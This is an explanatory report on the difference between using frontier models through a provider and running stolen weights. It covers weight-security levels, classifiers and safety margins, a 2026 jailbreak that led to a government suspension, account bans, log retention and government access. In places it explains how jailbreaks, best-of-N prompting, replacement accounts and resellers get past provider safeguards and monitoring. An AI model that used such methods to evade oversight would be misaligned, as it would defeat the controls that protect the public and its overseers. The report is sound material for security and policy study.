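# Using an AI model through its provider or secretly holding a copy of its weights

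## What API access gives a user and what a stolen copy gives a thief

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Differences in ability between models come mostly from their weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the program answers well. The weights are stored as an ordinary but very large computer file. RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose study of how to protect this file became the field's usual standard, puts the size of leading models in the terabytes. Many laptops can store no more than one terabyte.

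A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through specialised chips. For GPT-4, RAND cites a training cost of $78 million and an estimate that the work would take a single chip thousands of years. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips. The user loads the weights onto them and enters a prompt as tokens, which are pieces of words (about four tokens to every three words). The chips use the weights and the prompt to produce one more token, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024.

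Most users never hold a model's weights. They use the model through a provider, the company that runs it on computers it controls, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, or a cloud firm acting for them. The user sends requests and receives answers through either a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Here, both count as API access because the weights never leave the provider's machines. The alternative, covert possession, is holding and running a copy of the weights without the developer knowing.

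### One request, followed twice

Suppose someone pastes a few hundred lines of server code into a chat window and asks where an attacker could break in. Defenders and attackers both ask this routinely, and their wording may be identical.

Encryption protects the request from eavesdroppers on its way to the provider, but the provider can read it because the model only works on readable text. The request includes a credential, either a login or an API key (which works like a long password for programs), that ties it to an account and usually to a means of payment. The provider can reject a banned account or an invalid key before the model processes the request. It can also slow the user down. RAND's recommended protections include a cap on the number of answers per credential, because someone who asks enough questions can extract much of a model's ability from its answers alone.

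The request then goes to a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Requests that pass go to the model, often preceded by instructions that the provider has added and the user never sees. The provider also decides which version of the model answers. The answer can go through a classifier again on its way back, and the provider may alter it, so an API user does not necessarily receive everything the model wrote. For example, Anthropic has a small model, Haiku 4.5, shorten and paraphrase passages that its larger Fable 5 writes between tool uses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. The aim is to make the text less useful to rivals who would train their own models on it.

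Last, the provider can record the request, the answer and the account details in a query log, unless the customer has a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps neither requests nor answers after serving them. Staff and software can then search the log for patterns that no single request would show. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists both real-time classifiers and slower work, such as offline monitoring and threat intelligence, as safeguards against weapons misuse.

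All of these checkpoints are software that someone can leave switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' traffic without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. According to ai.rud.is, the same setting also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could search them afterwards with another model. Apart from deliberate safety testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, none of which showed worrying misuse.

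A stolen copy running on a machine the thief controls answers the same question about as well as the paying customer's version, because the chips do the same arithmetic with the same weights. According to RAND, the only other things the thief needs are computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. The thief needs no credential, nobody outside scores the request, and the only log is one the thief chooses to keep.

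*חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, says a thief could run the model without its developer's supervision and without some of its safety mechanisms. Models are trained to decline certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps doing so until the thief trains that behaviour out. The provider's classifiers are separate from the weights, so the thief runs the model without them. Anthropic's products show how much can depend on these classifiers. The public could use Fable 5, while Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for invited organisations because of its hacking ability. The two have identical weights, as ai.rud.is notes, but Fable 5 ran behind broader classifiers. A thief who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the restricted model.

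A thief without enough chips has to rent them from a company that can see the account and the load on the machines, and can shut them off. NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, observed in its study of openly published weights that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects whether a legal demand to take a model down can work. The same applies to stolen models. Renting is a real weakness for a criminal group, but probably a small one for a government with its own data centres.

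| | API access | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the use? | The provider, or a government acting through it | The thief, or whoever controls the computers the thief uses |
| Who can see it? | The provider, within the limits of any retention agreement | The thief; a landlord may notice that something large is running |
| Who can change the model? | The provider, at any time | The thief, on that copy only |
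| Who pays for the computers? | The provider, which recovers the cost in fees | The thief |
| Does the model improve? | Yes, when the provider releases a better version | Only if the thief trains it further |

The first row has already mattered in practice. Customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. The bottom two rows favour the customer, and the last is easy to underrate. A thief who takes only the weights can run the current model for as long as the chips last, but is no closer to building the next one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that the know-how behind a model is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and what the staff know.

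### A copy nobody can recall and a copy nobody knows about

A thief's hold on stolen weights can be permanent or secret without being both, though people often mention the two properties together.

Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights, because it is a file on someone else's disk with no connection to the original. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta's model was online and in the news by March 2023, but nobody could undo the leak.

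In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key that opened, among other models, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. They could reach the model for roughly two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors' access was covert but could be revoked because they never had a copy of the weights.

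A thief is also less certain that the theft is still secret than that it has the weights. It can confirm that it has them by checking a disk, but a developer that has discovered the theft may well keep quiet about it. The thief can still use the copy after discovery, though the developer and its government can then prepare for that use.

A stolen copy could plausibly stay secret for a long time. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who settle into a network, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. This evidence isn't conclusive for weights, because moving terabytes out of a building is more conspicuous than moving a folder of documents, and RAND counts the file's size as an advantage for the defender.

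### Who could get a copy

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to get at model weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers' operations into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the category of attacker each should withstand.

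| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
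| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

The line between criminals and states therefore falls between SL3 and SL4, but the same country can be on both sides of the line between SL4 and SL5. RAND describes OC4 operations as ones the top states can run more than a hundred times a year, and OC5 operations as the few they care about most. Whether SL4 would be enough against a given government depends heavily on how badly that government wants the weights.

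RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. API access is part of the difficulty. A model that millions of people can query has to run on machines connected to the internet, whereas the SL5 benchmark keeps weights on a completely isolated network except for production use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* outlines a purpose-built facility that would protect running models at this level, with one-way data links and operating constraints such as limited connectivity and fixed software. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims to turn the idea into requirements for data centres, is still at its first revision. Experts disagree about how much of this is necessary. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, and others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

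As of December 2026, the leading companies are well below the top of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a 4 December *Financial Times* report on security reviews of the two companies, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models. The rating measures how hard a theft would be and is not evidence that one has taken place.

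Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Faisal adds that Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic's objection has some merit, because an outsider can miss a control as easily as a weakness. But Anthropic's own Risk Report, published in August 2026, described nearly the same limit to its security. As ai.rud.is reads the report, the company designs its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. The exclusion of some insiders may also help explain the words "just below", since RAND includes insider threats in SL3.

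The August document lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people for any access, hardware security keys, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. These limits make a large file slow to steal. Copying two terabytes through a channel limited to 10 megabits a second would take more than 18 days, which makes the theft harder to hide. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and did not indicate which six, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work as a set.

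Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that the measures Rosen has in mind to close the gap could slow the companies' development of new models. These measures include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that both companies have been recruiting from US intelligence.

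Anthropic expects theft of its weights to become harder to prevent. It is spreading its computing across more suppliers, some with weaker security than others, and it thinks attackers' skills will improve faster than defences as models advance. It also expects the weights to become more worth stealing, because stricter checks on customers, limits on zero data retention and defences against copying a model through the API all make it harder to get unsupervised use of a model by other means.

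## How a provider patches, limits and cuts off access

A provider can restrict a user in seven main ways: train the model to refuse, screen requests with safeguard classifiers, pass blocked requests to a weaker model, cap usage, ban accounts, check identities, and exclude whole countries or companies. Some of these controls act on a single request within seconds, while others act on a person or a company, sometimes months after the misuse began. All of them also restrict some honest customers.

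### Stopping a request

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests, which builds the behaviour into its weights. The content of the conversation triggers the refusal. Fixing a weak spot is slow because the developer has to retrain the model, and the next model may do worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations in its own app improved the results, and a provider can rewrite such instructions without retraining the model. The model rarely declined harmless questions, a mistake that hurts honest users.

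A safeguard classifier is easier to fix because it is a separate, smaller model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The classifiers act immediately, during the conversation.

Cybersecurity is especially hard to screen because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills, a problem known as dual use. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

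| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Test break-ins, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
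| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The large fraction in the third row is deliberate. No classifier sorts perfectly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Suppose, for example, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and truly harmful requests should score 70 or more. A provider that blocks at 70 catches them all only if the classifier never scores one below 70. If the provider blocks at 40, the classifier can underrate a harmful request by 30 points and still stop it, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

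The margin also weakens jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. On the same invented scale, a jailbreak that takes 20 points off every score lets through requests that should have scored 40 to 59, none of them harmful. One that takes off 50 points lets through much of what the provider most wants to stop. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before launch, outsiders in a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws spent over 1,000 hours looking for one in Fable 5 and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

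Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. It reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw them trigger on roughly 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The two figures measure different things, so both could be right, but neither shows how much the rate varied between users. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist could hardly use it, while someone drafting contracts might never have triggered a classifier.

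Narrowing that block took several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules on what to allow and what to block, and asked a range of experts to comment. They then used the rules to create new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. The 7 August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly got through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not, so professional drug developers still could not use the model for their work.

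A provider can widen the margin and still raise fewer false alarms if the classifier becomes more accurate. Anthropic reports doing both with Fable 5.1, compared with Fable 5 at launch.

A provider can pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When a request to Fable 5 was flagged in Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Through the API, a flagged request got no answer unless the developer had turned on this fallback. The switch is immediate, and an honest user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

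Anthropic at first hid from users some safeguards that applied to requests about developing advanced AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called these the damaging part of the safety story. Two days after launch, the software developer Willison (2026) posted Anthropic's apology and promise to make these safeguards visible too. Anthropic had hidden them because users can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. But customers who don't know they received a worse answer can't appeal, rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

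### Stopping a customer

Rate limits are the simplest control, because the provider doesn't have to judge what anyone is asking. They take effect as soon as a user reaches the cap, and among honest users they restrict the heaviest ones most. Providers often use them to ration computing power. When Fable 5 returned in July, for example, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week, after which they had to buy credits. Caps slow down bulk use such as distillation, but they do much less to hinder someone with a few careful questions. Price is also a weak limit, since $1,000 buys 20 million output tokens, or about 15 million words, at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million.

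Providers suspend or ban customers based on their behaviour over time. OpenAI monitors traffic to its models with the strongest hacking abilities and can temporarily withdraw access from a customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. The customer can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. If a business labels each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI can suspend a single user after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the system will occasionally flag legitimate security research.

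Anthropic bans accounts for reasons including repeated violations of its usage policy and sign-ups from unsupported locations. It reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed between 3% and 4% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. The figures count accounts, so someone who loses five accounts is counted five times.

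A provider can use identity checks to unlock a model's abilities as well as restrict them, because the checks supply information that no classifier can extract from a request. A hired tester and a criminal may ask for help with the same break-in, and the difference lies in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. OpenAI therefore reviews people and organisations before giving them access to Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. It does not approve applicants automatically, it forbids them to resell access, and it requires individuals to meet account-security requirements that include hardware security keys.

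Anthropic may ask users for identification when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number. Verification can fail because of a blurry photo or an expired passport. A user who passes can still lose access later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes a user whom Anthropic approved on 31 October 2026, reviewed again on 12 November, and then shut out.

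Exclusion by country or ownership is the bluntest control, since it applies even to customers who haven't misused the model. Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China. In September 2025 it extended the exclusion to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. An executive put the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

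The rule applies from the day Anthropic announces it, but it affects a particular company only once Anthropic identifies the company's owner, which can take a long time. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, kept reaching Claude indirectly. Honest employees of an excluded company lose access along with everyone else, and checks on individuals have had uneven results. According to EconoTimes, some users reported that Anthropic closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others reported keeping theirs.

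### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer at once. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

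The order was a letter from the Commerce Department that gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department cited its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Public reporting linked the letter to a fear that the jailbreak opened up the model's restricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits.

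Commerce sends such letters to chip exporters fairly regularly, but usually about particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown sees a deeper legal problem in the June letter's treatment of API access as a controlled release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export, because the user never receives the technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. A government can therefore cut off API access this way in practice, but whether it has the legal authority to do so is unsettled.

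Anthropic complied but objected. It considered the jailbreak narrow, meaning that the jailbreak unblocked one specific behaviour and did not expose what made the underlying model dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company then tested weaker models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit.

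Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on publicly available models. If the result is right, this technique gave attackers nothing new. The government may still have had a case, because officials worried about foreign intelligence services could take a bypass within three days of launch as a sign that worse ones would follow, and Anthropic itself expected people to find more. But that argument supports a quick fix better than it supports a ban on every foreigner. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd to bar Britain from the best models while favouring the export of advanced chips to China. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising its models as dangerous.

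Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
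- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak rates 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, while the same jailbreak today would rate 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

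The Amazon technique would presumably also rate 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. Measuring danger against what attackers can already do is sound. But Anthropic published the scale after making that same argument to the government, so others have good reason to try the scale on cases where the company has less at stake.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and US government researchers tested it. The 99% figure does not measure how well the model resists other techniques. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

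The shutdown had already created work for customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for every internal tool that called either model and to consider disabling or rerouting it. Someone running a stolen copy of Fable 5 would not have had to do this.

### What a ban costs the person banned

The June shutdown cut off every user because Anthropic switched off the model. Blocking one determined user is much harder, since the model stays on for everyone else and that user can come back through a new account, a reseller or a stolen key.

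Resellers in China sell access to Claude despite the official block. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing with roughly 30 tenants, six of which sell Chinese customers access to Claude, according to an occupant. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reports that the market has grown rapidly.

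Customers who break a provider's rules can together buy a great deal of service before the provider acts. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in violation of its policies or terms. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026) puts this at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. These figures cover every kind of violation, and many of the customers may never have returned after Anthropic acted.

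A simple model shows how bans affect a user who keeps opening new accounts. It assumes that an account has the same chance *p* of being banned in every month. The account is active in the first month, in the second with probability 1 − *p*, in the third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. These terms add up to 1/*p*, the average life of an account in months. If each replacement costs *c*, the user spends about *p* × *c* a month on replacements. The last column below assumes an invented price of $200.

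| Monthly chance of a ban | Average life | Chance of lasting six months | Replacement cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 74% | $10 |
| 20% | 5 months | 26% | $40 |
| 50% | 2 months | 2% | $100 |
| 90% | 1.1 months | about one in a million | $180 |

Even if a provider catches half of such accounts every month, this user's costs rise by only $100 a month. Lost time matters more, though perhaps only slightly. If the user needs a week to find a replacement account, a 20% monthly chance of a ban still leaves them with access about 95% of the time.

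Real accounts don't all face the same risk of being cut off. Some users whose posts EconoTimes describes said their paid access had lasted a year or longer, while the one whom Anthropic approved on 31 October lost it within two weeks. This variation helps the returning user. If half of all accounts face a 90% monthly risk and the other half 10%, the average risk is 50%, which suggests that accounts last two months on average. The true average is about five and a half months, because the safer accounts last much longer than the others.

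Nobody outside Anthropic can work out *p* from the 11.4 million bans, because the company does not say how many accounts were open or how long the banned ones had lasted. The chance also depends on what the user does. Someone in an unsupported country who asks for help with ordinary code probably attracts less attention than someone who uses the model to run an attack, so the users a provider most wants to remove should also lose their accounts fastest.

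A provider can make it more expensive for a user to return after losing access by detecting violations sooner, which raises *p*, or by requiring identification, which raises *c* because each new account then needs another person's documents. It can also link accounts that belong to the same user and close them together. These measures could make returning too expensive for a small criminal, but an intelligence service can pay almost any plausible replacement cost.

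A service that buys new accounts to replace those it loses has no guarantee of getting the same model from month to month, since the provider may have patched it between two accounts. The service also cannot take back the prompts it sent through the lost accounts. Anthropic keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to study new attacks.

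## What providers log and who can read it

A provider can keep more than a user's prompts. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers ChatGPT but not the content that businesses send through the API, OpenAI collects a user's name, date of birth, contact details, payment information and transaction history, along with prompts and any uploaded files, images or audio. It also records the user's IP address, device, browser and time zone, and the time of each request. Users who connect their phone's address book upload other people's details as well. Someone who signs up under a false name still leaves records of their payments, IP address and hours of use.

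### Why a month of requests reveals more than one

Suppose an account asks for a summary of the manual for one brand of office firewall. A week later it asks for a translation of a job advert from a foreign defence ministry, then a polite email inviting an official there to a conference, then a repair to a script that compresses files and uploads them in small pieces. Many people make requests like these for ordinary reasons, but together, from one account, they look like preparation for a break-in and identify the target. An intelligence service may worry more about revealing the target than about being caught. The exposure cost is what a user loses when a provider, or a government behind it, learns what the user asked. It can be high even if the model answered every request.

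Weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send each of several telltale requests. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to about 1 in 5,000, which is still too low to be useful. But if the clues are independent, each further one doubles the odds. After ten the chance is about 9%, and after twenty it is about 99%. Real clues overlap, because a hired security tester sends many of the same requests as an attacker, so the chance should rise more slowly. To combine the clues, the provider also has to have kept the earlier requests and know that all twenty came from the same user.

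### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all requests to its strongest models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Examples include state espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one will work.

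As of November, the retention rule covered every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026). It applies on every platform that offers these models, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but the rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that using the new models would override their negotiated agreements. These organisations could still use Anthropic's other models without retention.

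By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after automated systems flag it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. These limits protect honest customers from curious staff, but they protect a spy much less, because software examines the stored traffic anyway and reviewers are more likely to see a spy's conversations than most others.

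Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The legal exception can be broad, because a lawsuit against a provider can stop it from deleting users' data. In 2025 a federal judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied for several months.

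Banks and other regulated businesses found the 30-day rule difficult, so in September Anthropic announced an alternative for them. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account, under its encryption keys. Anthropic's software still analyses a rolling window of traffic, but alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. While Anthropic phases this in, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications. The real-time classifiers still screen these organisations' requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if the organisations misuse it.

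Sending alerts to the customer works well against a stolen password or a rogue employee. But if the customer is a front for an intelligence service, the alert goes to the people misusing the model. Anthropic presumably guards against this by choosing its customers carefully. It designed the system with the largest US banks and companies such as Visa and Comcast, and a front company would have trouble passing for one of those.

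### What OpenAI and Google keep

OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. The logs may include requests, answers and the scores that its classifiers assigned. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which leaves their content out of the logs. OpenAI said in August 2026, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, that it would keep offering this for its strongest models, with an addition called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns across requests that the customer stores, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Staff never see the text unless the customer shares it, but OpenAI can still act on the alert, which makes the system harder for a front company to exploit. OpenAI never offered zero data retention on its consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero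 data retention*.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. It promises the customer written notice first, which would be as useful to a spy as to an honest business.

Google's rules depend on where the customer buys the model. Its API for developers had the longest blanket retention period of the services compared here, at 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring* as of February 2026. Google had announced this period a little over a year earlier in an email, which Willison (2024) reproduced in *Preview*. In the email, Google said it would use the logs only to detect abuse and to make disclosures required by law. Google Cloud, which serves larger businesses, has separate rules for Google's own models and for those it resells, according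 to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Service | What the provider keeps by default | How long | How a customer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos | All requests and answers | At least 30 days | Zero retention for eligible organisations (Fable only, temporary), then storage in the customer's own cloud |
| OpenAI's API | Abuse logs, which may include requests and answers | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, if OpenAI approves |
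| Google's Gemini API | Requests, added context and answers | 55 days | None listed |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Requests from suspicious activity that needs investigation | Up to 90 days | A negotiated master agreement |
| Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's recent GPT models on Google Cloud | All requests and answers | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, if the model's developer offers and approves it |

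A longer retention period can come with a less complete record. On Google Cloud, someone who uses an ordinary Google model and never looks suspicious may leave no stored prompts, despite the 90-day retention limit. The same person using Fable 5 leaves a complete transcript for a month. Customers who buy Fable 5 through Google must agree to share this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

### How a record reaches a government

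Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so US law matters most. Investigators can get a user's name, address, IP address and login history with a subpoena, according to course slides from Stanford. They need a warrant to get the content of stored communications. A judge grants one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

This distinction comes from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) argues that the act covers chatbots, so prompts and answers both count as content. The center cites a warrant served on OpenAI as a sign that the federal government agrees. The law firm Perkins Coie says it is still an open question whether the Constitution's Fourth Amendment separately protects these conversations. The digital rights group EFF argues that it does.

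A foreign government usually has to ask the US Justice Department for content under a treaty, and the department then takes the request to an American judge. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia, send orders in serious criminal cases directly to the provider. The Act also requires American providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. OpenAI lets some customers keep their content in Europe or Japan, but a US court could still order the company to produce it.

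Intelligence agencies can get access more easily when the user is a foreigner overseas. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court approves the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then choose their own targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the target must be a non-American whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and the purpose must be to acquire foreign intelligence. The agency doesn't have to show probable cause or get an order for each person. The court's approvals cover broad categories of threat, and Defense One (2026) gives foreign hackers attacking US infrastructure as a possible example. The agencies target hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year this way, according to Michigan Public (2026).

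A company can challenge a Section 702 directive in court but can't ignore it. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on the programme, says the fine for refusing is $250,000 a day or more. AI providers probably fall within the law, because its definition of a provider is partly based on the Stored Communications Act. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to cover what Goitein (2026), a director at the Brennan Center, called "a dizzying range of U.S. companies".

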